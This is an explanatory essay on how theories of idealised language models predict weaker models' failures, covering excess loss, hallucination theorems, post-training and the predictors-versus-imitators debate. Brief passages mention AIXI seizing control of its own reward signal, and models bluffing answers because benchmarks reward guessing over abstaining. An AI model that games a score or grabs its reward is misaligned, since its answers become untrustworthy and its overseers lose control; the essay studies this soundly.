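# Predicting how weaker language models fail from theories of maximally capable ones

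## What is an idealised language model, and why reason about one?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and gives a probability to each token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word. To generate text, a computer draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude generate text this way, and so do the agents that write software.

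An idealised language model is an imagined model without some limit that every real model has, such as finite computation or errors in its probabilities. Nobody can build one, but a good deal of theory about language models describes them, partly because people who worried about very strong models had to start reasoning about them before any existed. Real models fall short of the ideal, some by much more than others, and it is far from obvious that a theory of the ideal can predict how they will fail.

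### Loss and excess loss

Developers train a language model by running it on an enormous amount of existing text and checking, at every position, what probability it assigned to the token that came next. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, measured in nats. It is 0 if the model assigned the token a probability of 1, 0.69 nats for a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 nats for 0.01. The model's loss is the average penalty per token. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to reduce the loss. A model with only this kind of training is called a base model.

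Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose that in some body of text, "the shop closes at" is followed by "five" 80% of the time and "six" 20% of the time, and nothing earlier in the text helps predict which. A model that predicts exactly these probabilities has a loss of 0.22 nats when the next word is "five" and 1.61 nats when it is "six", for an average of 0.50. No other prediction has a lower average loss. A model's excess loss is its average loss minus this minimum.

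| Prediction (five/six) | Loss in nats | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 70/30 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| 90/10 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| 50/50 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 99/1 | 0.93 | 0.43 |

Ten points of overconfidence brings a larger penalty than ten points of underconfidence. A model that puts 99% on "five" scores far worse than one that puts 50% on it, even though "five" is the most likely answer.

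The same split holds for any text. If p stands for the true probabilities and q for the model's, then

loss = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q).

The first sum is the entropy of the text, which no model can change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p and is zero only when the two are the same. So excess loss is this divergence, and *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) proves that minimising next-token loss is the same as minimising the distance from the true probabilities.

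A model can have a small average excess loss and still lack an ability. If one token in ten thousand depends on solving a hard problem, and a model that can't solve it incurs five extra nats of loss on each such token, the failure adds only 0.0005 nats per token to its average loss.

### Four ideals

The perfect predictor gives every next token its true probability, so its excess loss is zero. In the shop example, it predicts 80/20. It still can't predict with certainty when the next shop closes, and it would reproduce the mistakes of the people whose text it predicts. The definition doesn't specify how a model could arrive at these probabilities, including how much training text, memory and computing time it has.

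It also leaves open how much of the preceding text the predictor can use. Real models have a context window, a maximum number of tokens they can take into account at once. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, therefore define a best possible predictor for each context length and split a real model's loss into that predictor's loss plus the gap between the two. Strictly, then, there is a different perfect predictor for each context length, and its loss falls as the length grows, since extra text can't hurt a predictor that makes perfect use of it.

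The best learner from finite data has unlimited computation but limited training text. Suppose that text contains "the shop closes at" ten times, and the next word is "five" in seven of them. If the true rate is 80%, about one in five samples of ten would give this result. With no other evidence, the learner will predict something near 70/30 and have about 0.03 nats of excess loss, which more computation would not reduce. The learner also needs starting assumptions, because ten examples fit many different true rates, and the definition of this ideal doesn't supply those assumptions.

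The resource-limited ideal is the best possible model under a stated limit on memory or computation. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) gives a precise version, which is the transformer (the standard design for language models) with the lowest loss on the full distribution of text among all transformers with N parameters. This definition doesn't depend on training, so the best model of a given size may be one that no training run would find.

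Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted one formula to their losses:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where D is the number of training tokens. The constant stands for the perfect predictor's loss. The middle term is the price of limited size, so it measures how far the resource-limited ideal sits above the perfect predictor. The last term is the price of limited data, though it isn't a clean measure of the best learner from finite data, since it also includes whatever a single pass of ordinary training fails to extract from the text. For a model of 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives an excess loss of about 0.25 nats, a third of it from size and the rest from data. A model with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens comes out at about 0.9.

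The 1.69 is extrapolated by extending a curve of this particular shape to infinite model size and data, and it applies to one mixture of text, tokenized in one way. It is therefore an unreliable estimate of the floor for language in general, but the fit is good evidence that real models sit at measurably different distances above some floor.

Rohatgi (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied how many times worse a learned model can be than the best model in its class when no model in the class matches the truth exactly. For ordinary next-token prediction, this factor grows with the length of the text because small errors compound as the model builds on its own output. A more robust version of the training keeps the growth roughly proportional to length, and Rohatgi proved that no next-token-style objective can do better. So even the resource-limited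 ideal, which seems the most realistic of the idealised predictors, can overestimate how well a real model writes long documents.

A perfect goal-seeker, by contrast, is an imagined agent that always takes the action that best serves a fixed goal, which need not involve text. The standard formal example is computer scientist Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an agent with unlimited computation that chooses its actions to maximise a reward signal. *Unbounded analysis*, an article on the method of reasoning about agents with unlimited computing power, says AIXI can be fully specified only because an impermeable barrier separates it from its surroundings, letting only sensory information in and only actions out. If the agent could damage itself, for example by dropping an anvil on its own head, nobody would have a full specification. The ideal also leaves out where the goal came from and any mistakes the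 agent might make in pursuing it.

### How the perfect predictor entered the discussion

The idea predates language models that could hold a useful conversation. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated the entropy of English from experiments in which people guessed the next letter of a text. In the same paper, *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, he worked out some properties of an ideal predictor. Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist who worked on text compression, later connected ideal prediction to intelligence. A compressor that uses a model's probabilities needs −log₂ p bits to store a text with probability p, so better prediction means smaller files. In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, Mahoney observed that answering "What are roses?" seems to take the same knowledge of the world as filling the gap in "Roses are ___". In *Rationale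 for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2006), he concluded that ideal text compression would be equivalent to passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation.

The idea reached AI safety researchers through "Simulators", an essay that a writer using the name Janus published in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. Earlier theorists had mostly pictured a powerful AI as an agent with a goal, an oracle that answers questions or a genie that carries out orders. Janus argued that a model like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, is none of these. Its training objective is optimal inference over the training text, which means predicting what comes next from the text so far as well as the evidence allows. This follows from how the loss is calculated. Janus's larger claim was that such a model, when run in a loop, plays out whatever the text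 describes, whether a quarrel between two characters or a server's log file, roughly as the laws of physics play out whatever situation they start from. Janus called the model a simulator and the characters simulacra.

The theory bears on failure because it implies that the characters can have goals while the simulator has none, and that a very good simulator can produce a very foolish character. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in its introduction to the essay, describes a user who got a poor answer from the model, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer the same question and got a good one. The model already had the ability, but the first prompt led it to produce a different text. Critics dispute whether the training task implies a simulator. Janus's own claim is conditional on training having produced a model that fits its objective, and people can easily lose that condition when they retell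 the theory.

*The Limit of Language Models*, a later essay that builds on Janus's, argues that models optimised to predict humanity's text converge on general intelligence, and even on superintelligence. It reasons that GPT-3 is a model of language and language is a model of reality ("dogs are mammals" appears in print more often than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals), so GPT-3 is a model of reality. Text also includes log files of thermometer readings and reports of experiments, and predicting all of it perfectly would require learning whatever processes produced it. The ideal model would therefore learn at least everything humanity has recorded. The essay notes that this is specific to text, since optimising a system ever harder to win at the board game Go would not give it such knowledge.

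The essay's caveats weaken its argument considerably. Much human know-how was never written down. The data and design of any actual model will limit what it attains, so a bound that exists in principle may never appear in practice. The written record may also fit many possible universes besides ours, and a text predictor may have no way to learn what humanity is wholly ignorant of. The author still expects text prediction to scale to superintelligence in the limit.

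The argument is strong as a claim about the perfect predictor. For anything weaker, the opening chain of reasoning is the part most open to question, because modelling comes in degrees. A rough model of a patchy map may be a very poor guide to the territory, and the essay does not give the loss at which a particular ability should appear.

### What post-training changes

The perfect predictor is an ideal for base models, but hardly anyone uses a base model directly. Developers first turn it into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent through further training, called post-training. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) lists the usual methods as training on curated conversations, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and training against a written specification of how the model should behave. Reinforcement learning strengthens outputs that earn a high score, so once the score depends on finishing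 a task, the perfect goal-seeker becomes a relevant ideal too.

How much of the predictor survives post-training is unsettled. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, hold that a base model learns to simulate many characters and that post-training mostly selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. A good deal of evidence fits this view. For instance, base models already have an internal direction that marks out Assistant-like characters. But *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that post-trained models become better at distinguishing text they are producing as the Assistant from text they are reading, and that their range of likely outputs narrows sharply in the Assistant's role. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) likewise reports that some post-trained models can recognise their own output where base models can't.

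Marks and colleagues wrote a prompt in which a user offers two tasks and tosses a coin to choose between them. Heads meant a harmless question about dice, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water. The prompt ended just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, while its base model typically gave each side about half across many variants of the test. If the coin is fair, the post-trained model has an excess loss of roughly 1.7 nats on that token. Post-training made it a worse predictor here, which no theory of perfect prediction would have led anyone to expect.

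### Why bother with the ideal

The most obvious reason to study an idealised model is its simplicity. In 1950 Shannon described a program that would play perfect chess by searching every possible line of play to the end. No computer could run it, and 47 years passed before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but Shannon's description made clear what a chess program has to do. A century before Shannon, Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no machine could play chess at all. *unbounded analysis* uses these two cases to argue that someone who can't solve a problem even with infinite computing power is confused about what the problem is.

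Defining an ideal exactly also makes it clear what follows from it. When critics pointed out that AIXI would try to seize control of its own reward signal, nobody could reply that they had meant something else. Researchers can also do this kind of work before any strong model exists, and if a technology is dangerous, that is when they would most want it done.

Another reason to study the ideal is that real systems may move towards it. Base models do as their loss falls, because every reduction in loss brings their probabilities closer to the true ones on average. For agents, *unbounded analysis* offers an analogy with chess programs. Early programs had odd habits that came from their particular algorithms, while modern ones, to a human eye, just make good moves. The article claims only that more advanced agents "might be less idiosyncratic".

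Most of these theories have no term for a model's strength, so they make the same predictions for a model with an excess loss of 0.9 nats as for one at 0.25, though the two behave very differently. The persona selection model has this problem. When models stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, or miscounted the letter R in "strawberry", Marks and colleagues attributed the errors to the underlying model's limited capabilities, which keep it from accurately simulating a competent Assistant. They are probably right, but the theory gives no way to predict which tasks a given model will get wrong, and "limited capability" could explain any mistake. *unbounded analysis* calls this general fault a residual term, meaning a symbol that stands for the confusing part of a problem without any account of how to calculate it.

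A theory of an ideal model can do better if it includes a separate term for how far real models fall short of the ideal. More context never hurts a perfect predictor. Shi and colleagues added a term for the gap between a real model and the best possible one, and argued that this gap widens as the text gets longer. They predicted from this that a real model should have a best context length, beyond which more text makes it worse, and that this length should grow with the amount of training data. They then trained a half-depth version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on between 200 million and 750 million tokens of web text. There was a best context length for each amount of data, and it increased with more data.

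## What would a perfect predictor of text still get wrong?

A perfect predictor of text would reproduce people's mistakes, and no further training on text could fix this. Real models also produce falsehoods that nobody ever wrote, such as made-up birthdays. A theorem gives a minimum rate for these falsehoods, but it applies to models that learn from a finite amount of text, not to a perfect predictor.

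### Copied errors

Suppose that when people online ask which colour angers a bull, 70% of the replies are "red", a common misconception, and 30% are correct. The perfect predictor gives "red" a probability of 0.7. Sampling from its probabilities will repeat the misconception 70% of the time, and always choosing the most likely answer will repeat it every time. More computation or data can't help, because 0.7 is already the correct probability for that reply.

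Cleo Nardo argues in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023) that a model that fits internet text perfectly will still repeat answers from fiction, myth and jokes, even with unlimited computation, data and algorithmic efficiency. Nardo's examples include a magic ring forged in Mount Doom, the existence of seven archangels, and the answer "A stick" to "What's brown and sticky?" *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes much the same point with a bound. If a fixed share of the training data is false, the expected rate of false output stays above zero however much data there is.

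Nardo adds that better models are more likely to repeat common misconceptions. This doesn't follow from the argument about the ideal predictor. A small model that has barely picked up the idea about bulls might give "red" a probability of 0.2, which should rise towards the ideal predictor's 0.7 as the model's loss falls. But a model that has learned the popular answer and missed the correction might start at 0.9, and its probability would fall as it improved. We can work out the final probability from the ideal predictor, but only measurements on models of different sizes can show whether they approach it from above or below.

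Putting the question to a smart and honest character in the prompt makes correct answers more likely, but Nardo argues that stronger praise can backfire. If the prompt gives the character an IQ of 9,000, the text most likely comes from bad fiction, where supposed geniuses often make stupid mistakes. Adding that the story is definitely 100% true doesn't help much, because a fiction writer could have written that too.

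Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety theorist, distinguishes making an error from predicting someone else's, which can take more skill. A model that copies a person's errors need not be as error-prone as that person, just as an actor could play you well enough to make your mistakes at the right moments without being as error-prone as you are.

A pupil who forgets to carry might write 47 + 38 = 75 and 26 + 17 = 33 on a worksheet where the next sum is 59 + 24. A perfect predictor would put most of its probability on 73, which requires the ability to add and to notice how this pupil adds wrongly. A weak model might put most of its probability on 73 for no good reason, or on 81. Anyone marking the worksheet would mark all of these answers wrong.

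So a wrong answer alone is poor evidence of what a model can't do. One easy check is to change the prompt. If the model gets 59 + 24 right when the sum appears in a textbook's answer key, the first error was copied. If it still fails, the ability is probably missing. Yudkowsky's point is about the training task, though, and critics replied that a predictor with limited resources wouldn't learn to model most people's random slips.

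### Invented facts

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none in the right season. The internet presumably isn't full of wrong birthdays for Kalai, so the model can't have been copying. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

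Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model which predicts text well should make errors like this, at a rate that can be estimated by counting facts in its training text. Their result covers only arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from rules, such as a birthday or what somebody had for lunch. Systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, follow from rules that a model can learn, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get those wrong.

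Suppose the training text contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of those birthdays appear only once.

The next birthday statement from the same sources has about a 20% chance of being about someone new. If we remove one of the 10,000 statements at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining 9,999 don't mention that birthday, because 20% of the statements are one-offs. The next statement is in nearly the same position as the removed one, so its chance of being about someone new is about the same. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing and which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953.

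Now suppose the model is calibrated, which here means that the probabilities it gives to statements match, on average, how often such statements occur. New birthdays make up about 20% of future statements, so the model must give about 20% of its probability to birthdays missing from its training text. Nothing in that text shows which of these are true. If the model generates 10,000 birthday statements, about 2,000 will be about people missing from the text, and with 365 possible dates, five or six of those will be correct. The other 1,995 or so, just under 20% of the total, will be false.

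This is an estimate rather than a guarantee. The 2025 theorem gives the guarantee, and it also allows for questions and for the answer "I don't know", which the original left out. With a probability of at least 99%,

rate of false answers ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of one-off facts, E is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training examples and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. With 10,000 examples the third term is 0.90, so the guarantee is empty and only the estimate is left. With 2 million one-offs among 10 million examples, the third term shrinks to 0.04 and a calibrated model must answer falsely at least 15% of the time. The same theorem describes an efficient algorithm that is perfectly calibrated and errs at most 20.4% of the time on those numbers, so the floor can't be much higher than this.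 (The 2023 version subtracts 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones, which for birthdays is 0.82, and so it guarantees nothing in this example.)

The proof reduces generating statements to classifying them as true or false. Suppose half the statements in a set are true and half are random errors, and a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/364. If a person's birthday was not in the training data, the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold. It therefore rejects every date, including the true one, and misjudges the true half of these statements. One question in five is like this, so the model misjudges 10% of the whole set. Kalai and colleagues prove that the rate of false answers is at least about twice this error rate, which gives the 20% again.

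A model can go below the floor by giving up calibration. For example, a model that gives the right date for everyone in its training text and answers "I don't know" for everyone else never makes a mistake. But it answers "I don't know" 20% of the time, while the training text always gives a date, so its δ is 0.2, which cancels the floor exactly.

Ordinary training should bring δ close to zero if it keeps reducing the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the loss when one scales the model's favoured answers up or down together, so if δ isn't zero, some rescaling would lower the loss. OpenAI's GPT-4 fits this pattern. Its base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but became less so after reinforcement learning.

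### Which ideal the theorem is about

The theorem covers any algorithm that learns from finite data, even one with unlimited computation. A perfect predictor already has the true probabilities, so if the text contains no false birthdays, it gives them a probability of zero. Kalai and colleagues point this out, and add that a model would need a prohibitive amount of training data to match the true distribution. Kalai and Vempala remark that even an ideal superintelligent model should hallucinate if its goal is predictive accuracy. That is true of a brilliant learner that has never come across the fact, but not of a perfect predictor.

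The theorem assumes a fixed world, in which every fact is already settled, but much real text reports things that nothing earlier determines, such as last night's football score. Even a perfect predictor can only assign the right probability to each possible score, so a match report generated from it would contain a made-up score.

The theorem covers every learning algorithm, including weak ones, which is unusual for a claim about ideal models. A smaller or worse-trained model that is calibrated has at least the same minimum error rate, and any errors from its other flaws add to that. A developer who could count the facts that appear only once in a body of text could forecast this minimum for every calibrated model trained on it, whatever its size.

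That forecast rests on strong assumptions. Kalai and Vempala assume that each document states at most one fact, that the training text contains no errors, that false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and that nothing in the text makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another. The 2025 version also assumes that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. It predicts more errors where this assumption fails or the text contains mistakes, which seems right. Kalai and Vempala are more cautious, and allow that some complications of real text, such as documents with several facts each, could lower the minimum error rate.

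### Tests of the predicted rate

Miao and Kearns (2025) ran the first direct test in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They changed how often facts repeated to vary the share that appeared only once from 0 to 100%. As that share increased, the rate of false statements rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

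At the top of that range, the theorem's floor for a calibrated model would be 100%, and these models' rate was half that. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the floor is the share of one-offs minus miscalibration, and miscalibration rose along with the share. But the share alone predicted the rate poorly. Miao and Kearns tried to fit exact coefficients, but these varied a lot between models and datasets, so they settled for the direction of the effect.

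They also fine-tuned versions of T5 and GPT-2, two older families of language model, on 10,000 synthetic biographies. Fewer one-offs again meant fewer false statements. Then they deliberately miscalibrated the models by repeating a small part of the training data. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut the smallest T5 model's false statements by roughly 40%. The same treatment made GPT-2 worse, and GPT-2 improved only when the repetition came early, and then by 8–10%. So some kinds of miscalibration can reduce false statements, as the theorem permits, but others don't.

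Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether models can generally avoid inventing facts by giving up calibration. Under assumptions close to Kalai and Vempala's, they proved that this works only if the model makes no new statements. If one unseen statement in a thousand is true, any model that gives some probability to unseen statements will, with at least 99.9% probability, give some to false ones. They tested this with simple word-prediction models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, asking human and AI judges whether each output could be a review. The share of outputs judged not to be possible reviews closely tracked the share that weren't in the training data. This is weak support for a theory of invented facts, since text that doesn't read like a review is mostly garbled rather than plausible and false. Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the relation holds for modern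 models.

Outsiders can rarely see a commercial model's training data, so they can't count the facts that appear in it only once. Two studies used an academic paper's citation count as a stand-in for how often its details appear in the text. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) confirmed that citation counts correlate with how often titles turn up in Google searches and in a large searchable body of text, and found across models and disciplines that invented authorship becomes rarer as citations rise. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced the details of computer science papers almost word for word when the papers had more than about 1,000 citations. That study's instructions didn't let the model say "I don't know", which would have inflated its errors.

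The theorem would suggest this direction, but it doesn't easily explain the threshold. Kalai and Vempala had observed that references usually appear more than once, at least on CVs and in publication indexes, so their theorem gives no reason for a model to invent them. A paper with 200 citations has almost certainly appeared in the training text many times. If the model still gets its authors wrong, the floor for facts that appear only once isn't the explanation, and limited memory is the obvious candidate, as Kalai and Vempala suggested.

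Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, treat a model as a store with limited memory that must recognise a sparse set of true facts among many plausible claims. Even with perfect data and optimal training, the best strategy is to give high confidence to some false claims rather than to abstain or forget some of the facts. This result is about the ideal model under limited resources, so the effect should weaken as models grow, unlike the one-off floor.

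### How far the theorem reaches

In Kalai and Vempala's framework, a statement counts as true if it can occur in the source text. Das and Srivastava point out that if a model is trained on Wikipedia, anything it generates that isn't in Wikipedia is a hallucination, even if it is true. This hardly matters for birthdays, since guesses at unseen ones are nearly always wrong. But it matters a great deal for anything a model could work out, because a correct deduction would count as a hallucination if Wikipedia didn't state it.

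Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) press this objection in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. If every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, and true ones are rare, no learner could discover anything. They add a middle group of statements that the training data makes plausible but doesn't settle. If each of these has a 50% chance of being true, a model that generates them will on average make one discovery for every falsehood. At 10%, it will produce nine falsehoods per discovery.

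They then trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties, and changes to DNA sequences with given effects, while controlling the share of one-off facts. A larger share led to more discoveries in both tasks and in two families of open-weight models, though the relation weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated. The share of one-off facts therefore predicts correct discoveries as well as invented birthdays. Whether a model's guesses tend to be correct depends on how much structure the field has and how much of it the model has learned. A fact that is arbitrary for a weak model may be partly predictable for a strong one, which limits any forecast based only on the number of one-offs.

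The theorem is also limited to base models. Post-training reduces some copied errors, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, and could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know" whenever it lacks a fact. Kalai and colleagues prove that such a model is possible with a simple example, which answers from a database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. They blame the way developers grade models for the survival of invented facts. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", even a random guess at a birthday is worth 1/365 of a point on average, so guessing is the best policy whatever the test-taker believes. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they looked at use this kind of grading.

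Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make the same case in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in Nature. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than its GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three-quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstains more and makes far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold in the question and setting the penalty to match. If the threshold is 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a random guess at someone's birthday has an expected score of about −9.

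This prediction treats the model as a perfect goal-seeker whose goal is a test score. It is sound for a model trained hard on such a score, and it explains why models might keep inventing facts despite efforts to stop them. But it doesn't show how much of any real model's bluffing comes from the tests. OpenAI acknowledges in *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language companion to the 2025 paper, that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. They have an effect when developers train models to do well on them, and people outside the companies can't easily see how much developers do this.

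| Error | Which ideal predicts it | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a misconception, joke or piece of fiction as fact | Perfect predictor | Post-training for accuracy; often a prompt that makes a reliable source likelier |
| Making up the outcome of an event that no earlier text settles | Perfect predictor | Looking it up, or answering "I don't know" |
| Inventing an arbitrary fact that the training text lacks | Best learner from finite data | Text that states the fact, a lookup, or giving up calibration and answering "I don't know" |
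| Garbling a fact that the training text states many times | Resource-limited ideal | More memory, or a lookup |
| Guessing confidently because a wrong answer costs nothing | Perfect goal-seeker, with a test score as its goal | Grading that penalises wrong answers more than abstentions |

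## When does a conclusion about the ideal hold for a weaker model?

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. He was responding to the common argument that a language model that learns by imitating human text can never become smarter than the people who wrote it.

Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves. Writing an entry is easy, because you can pick 101 and 103, multiply them and put the product, 10,403, first. But a model that predicts the page from left to right gets 10,403 first and has to find the factors. If the primes are 300 digits long, no published method could do this in a reasonable time. Yudkowsky's other example uses a hash function, which scrambles a piece of text into a short string. Anyone can compute a hash and write it down followed by the original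 text, but predicting the text from the hash means reversing the function, which is practically impossible.

He also gave more ordinary examples, such as the results section of a scientific paper, or a rap battle that took someone an hour to write and that the model must predict in real time. He concluded that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if models trained on it came to think as humans do.

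### The replies

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that in the limit such a model would be much smarter than a human and would think very differently. But he expected AI to transform the world well before any model came near that limit, and he thought we couldn't work out from the loss function alone how a model short of the limit does its most useful thinking. The model might do that thinking in order to predict what people write, or the thinking might come from predicting, step by step, what a thinking person would write.

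Christiano suggested a way to test whether some of a model's ability comes from copying useful human steps. The model first predicts how a news story will turn out, then continues a text in which somebody reasons about the story. If the second forecast is better, some of its ability comes from copying. A perfect predictor would gain almost nothing from this, but real models do gain from writing out their reasoning. Developers have since built families of models that write out their reasoning before answering, though post-training explains some of that gain.

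He also doubted that the difficulty of the task means much. When another commenter asked why, Christiano described a game of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA. Perfect play requires breaking RSA, so in a sense the game is much harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. Yet a player who ignores the encrypted move and picks at random will win a third of the time. If you train a program on this game and it wins 33% of the time, you learn nothing interesting about the program from the difficulty of perfect play.

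Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, replied the next day. He accepted that predicting internet text is a task of unlimited difficulty, but argued that the same is true of what human brains do. Brains work partly by predicting sensory input, and doing that perfectly would require understanding everything in the observable universe that can be understood. We don't conclude that people are close to that level of understanding. Some people also try to predict winning lottery numbers, and we learn very little about them from the fact that the task is impossible.

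In Kulveit's view, the behavior that would minimize a system's loss is a poor guide to what the system will do, because every real system has limited resources for reducing its errors. A model with limited resources would waste them by trying to predict a person's random slips, but it might well learn the person's systematic errors, often by running something like the process that produces them in that person.

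Yudkowsky's defenders thought Kulveit had missed the point. A commenter called BabyBeluga had met skilled Google engineers who believed that even huge neural networks must stop at human level because the internet is human-level, and who changed their minds on hearing the hash example. In the LessWrong discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, another defender argued that training pushes a model down the slope of its loss, and that Yudkowsky's examples show this slope doesn't flatten out when the model reaches human ability. This argument doesn't depend on how low the loss could go in principle.

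The defence succeeds against the claim that human text sets a ceiling. Kulveit didn't dispute that conclusion, only the reasoning that compared the difficulty of the two tasks.

The training objective rewards ability beyond the human level, but we can't infer from it how far a given model will get or what it will learn first. One commenter in the *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* thread doubted that a model's abilities at implausible levels of performance are evidence about its dangers at plausible ones. Another replied that a system needn't be able to reverse hashes to be dangerous. That is true, but the case for danger at plausible levels then has to rest on evidence about those levels.

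### Four inferences

A weaker model can't do anything the ideal can't, as long as the ideal is at least as capable in every relevant respect. For example, if a page of text ends just before somebody tosses a fair coin, a perfect predictor can't predict the result with more than 50% accuracy, and neither can any other model that reads the same page. If a weaker model could, better predictions would be possible, and the perfect predictor wouldn't be perfect.

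The proviso is easy to violate. A perfect predictor with a context window of 1,000 tokens can't recall a name that last appeared 5,000 tokens earlier, but a much worse model with a longer window might. Similarly, the best learner can't learn a birthday missing from its training text, but a poor learner can if it has more training text that includes the birthday.

Readers can also mistake something the ideal doesn't do for something it can't do. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, titotal argued that a model trained only on chess games between humans would learn to play human chess, however good its predictions, and that the chess program Stockfish would beat it easily. Tom Shlomi replied that if the game records named the winner before listing the moves, you could get superhuman play by starting the text with a statement that White wins.

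Suppose that in some chess position, people playing White choose a safe move 90% of the time and win 40% of those games, and choose a sacrifice 10% of the time and win 80% of those. White then wins 44% of all the games, and 18% of those wins (8 out of 44) come from the sacrifice. So a perfect predictor conditioned on White winning will play the sacrifice 18% of the time instead of 10%. This is better than the average player in the data, but much weaker than Stockfish.

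The ideal predictor's abilities don't carry over to weaker models. A perfect predictor could factor the products of primes on Yudkowsky's list, but no real model can do so when the primes have 300 digits. Another example, from Shlomi, is a text that lists a logic circuit's outputs before its inputs. Predicting it perfectly would require solving search problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently, and he thought a future GPT-9 would almost certainly not manage it. We can't infer from the ideal where a given model will fall between random guessing and perfect prediction.

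A weaker model won't necessarily make the ideal model's errors either. Suppose someone has written "definately" twice in a long forum post. A perfect predictor will probably notice and misspell the word the third time. A weak model that misses the pattern may write "definitely" because that is the most common spelling, so it can spell better than the perfect predictor despite predicting the text less well.

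Finally, the ideal may avoid an error that weaker models make. Chess analysis rarely describes a queen as captured when it is still on the board, so a perfect predictor would rarely write this. A commenter in the *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* thread reported that ChatGPT made this mistake in 2023, and used it to explain an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. On this account, once the model has written the mistake, it treats it as part of the game and its later text gets worse. Another commenter objected that a sufficiently reliable model should drift back towards normal text. Either could happen with an imperfect model, and we can't predict which from the fact that a perfect predictor rarely makes the mistake. Limited memory can also cause errors that the ideal never makes.

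### Limits and limit systems

A model's closeness to the ideal is not enough to justify these inferences, because a conclusion that is true of the ideal can be far from true of the models that approach it. John Norton (2012) explains why in *Approximation and Idealization*.

Norton, a philosopher of science, calls an inexact description of a system an approximation. An idealization is a second system, real or imaginary, whose properties inexactly describe the first. When a stone falls through thin air, "its speed is gt" is an approximation, and a stone falling in a vacuum is an idealization. Whether an idealization works depends on which property you want to predict. A clay brick can stand in for a wooden block if you want to know how the block stacks, but not if you want to know whether it floats.

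Many idealizations take something to infinity, and Norton uses simple shapes to show that this can go wrong. But it works when a sphere of radius 1 is stretched into a longer and longer capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends. The ratio of the capsule's surface area to its volume approaches 2, which is also the ratio for an infinite cylinder, the limit of the shapes. The infinite cylinder is therefore a good idealization of a long capsule.

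Stretching the same sphere into longer and longer ellipsoids, shaped like rugby balls, also gives the infinite cylinder as the limit shape. The cylinder's ratio is 2, but the ellipsoids' ratios approach 3π/4, or about 2.36, because an ellipsoid tapers however long it is. Using the cylinder to estimate the ratio for a very long ellipsoid therefore gives an answer about 15% too low, and making the ellipsoid longer doesn't remove the error.

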